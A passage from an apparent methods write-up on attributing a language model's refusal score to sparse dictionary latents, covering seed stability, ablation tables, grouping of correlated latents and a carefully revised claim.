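The researcher then trains nine more dictionaries with new seeds, keeping the prompts and the language model fixed. C has a close match in all nine, with credits between 0.74 and 0.86. Only five have matches for both A and B, and the other four divide the same material differently. Counting the original, six dictionaries contain both latents. A ranks first in four of them and B in two, so eight of the 15 pairs of dictionaries differ in which latent ranks first, a flip rate of 53%. But when the researcher applies the grouping rule in each new dictionary and removes the whole group, the refusal score always falls by 1.9 to 2.1.

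The ablations in the original dictionary help to explain this:

| Latents removed | Drop in refusal score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 2.0 |
| A and C | 1.3 |
| Random pairs with similar firing rates | 0.1 |

Removing A and B together lowers the refusal score by more than twice the sum of their individual drops, so each can largely replace the other. The correlation of 0.9 alone couldn't have shown this. C would rank as the most important latent if we used only single ablations, but its effect is additive with A's. Both A and B raise the refusal score in every combination, so the claim that their effects are positive also passes this test.

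To add a correlated feature, the researcher gives the original dictionary some extra latents and continues training. One of them, D, takes over the part of A that fired on explosives. C keeps its 0.80, and the total is still 2.8, but the other credits depend on the grouping:

| Grouping | Credits |
|---|---|
| No groups | A 0.60, B 0.875, D 0.525 |
| A with B, D separate | A and B 1.40, D 0.60 |
| A with D, B separate | A and D 1.05, B 0.95 |
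| A, B and D together | 2.00 |

Without groups, A's share drops from 38% to 21% and B overtakes it. Leaving D out of the original group would cut that group's share from 71% to 50%. But D correlates at 0.8 with the original A, so it belongs in the group under the rule the researcher wrote down at the start, and the group's credit stays at 2.0.

The researcher then rewrites the claim, dropping the 38% figure and the statement that A is the main cause: "On prompts like these, the latents for weapons and violence together raise this model's refusal score by about 2.0, and the latent for private data raises it by about 0.8. The latents for weapons and violence can largely replace each other, and we do not rank them."
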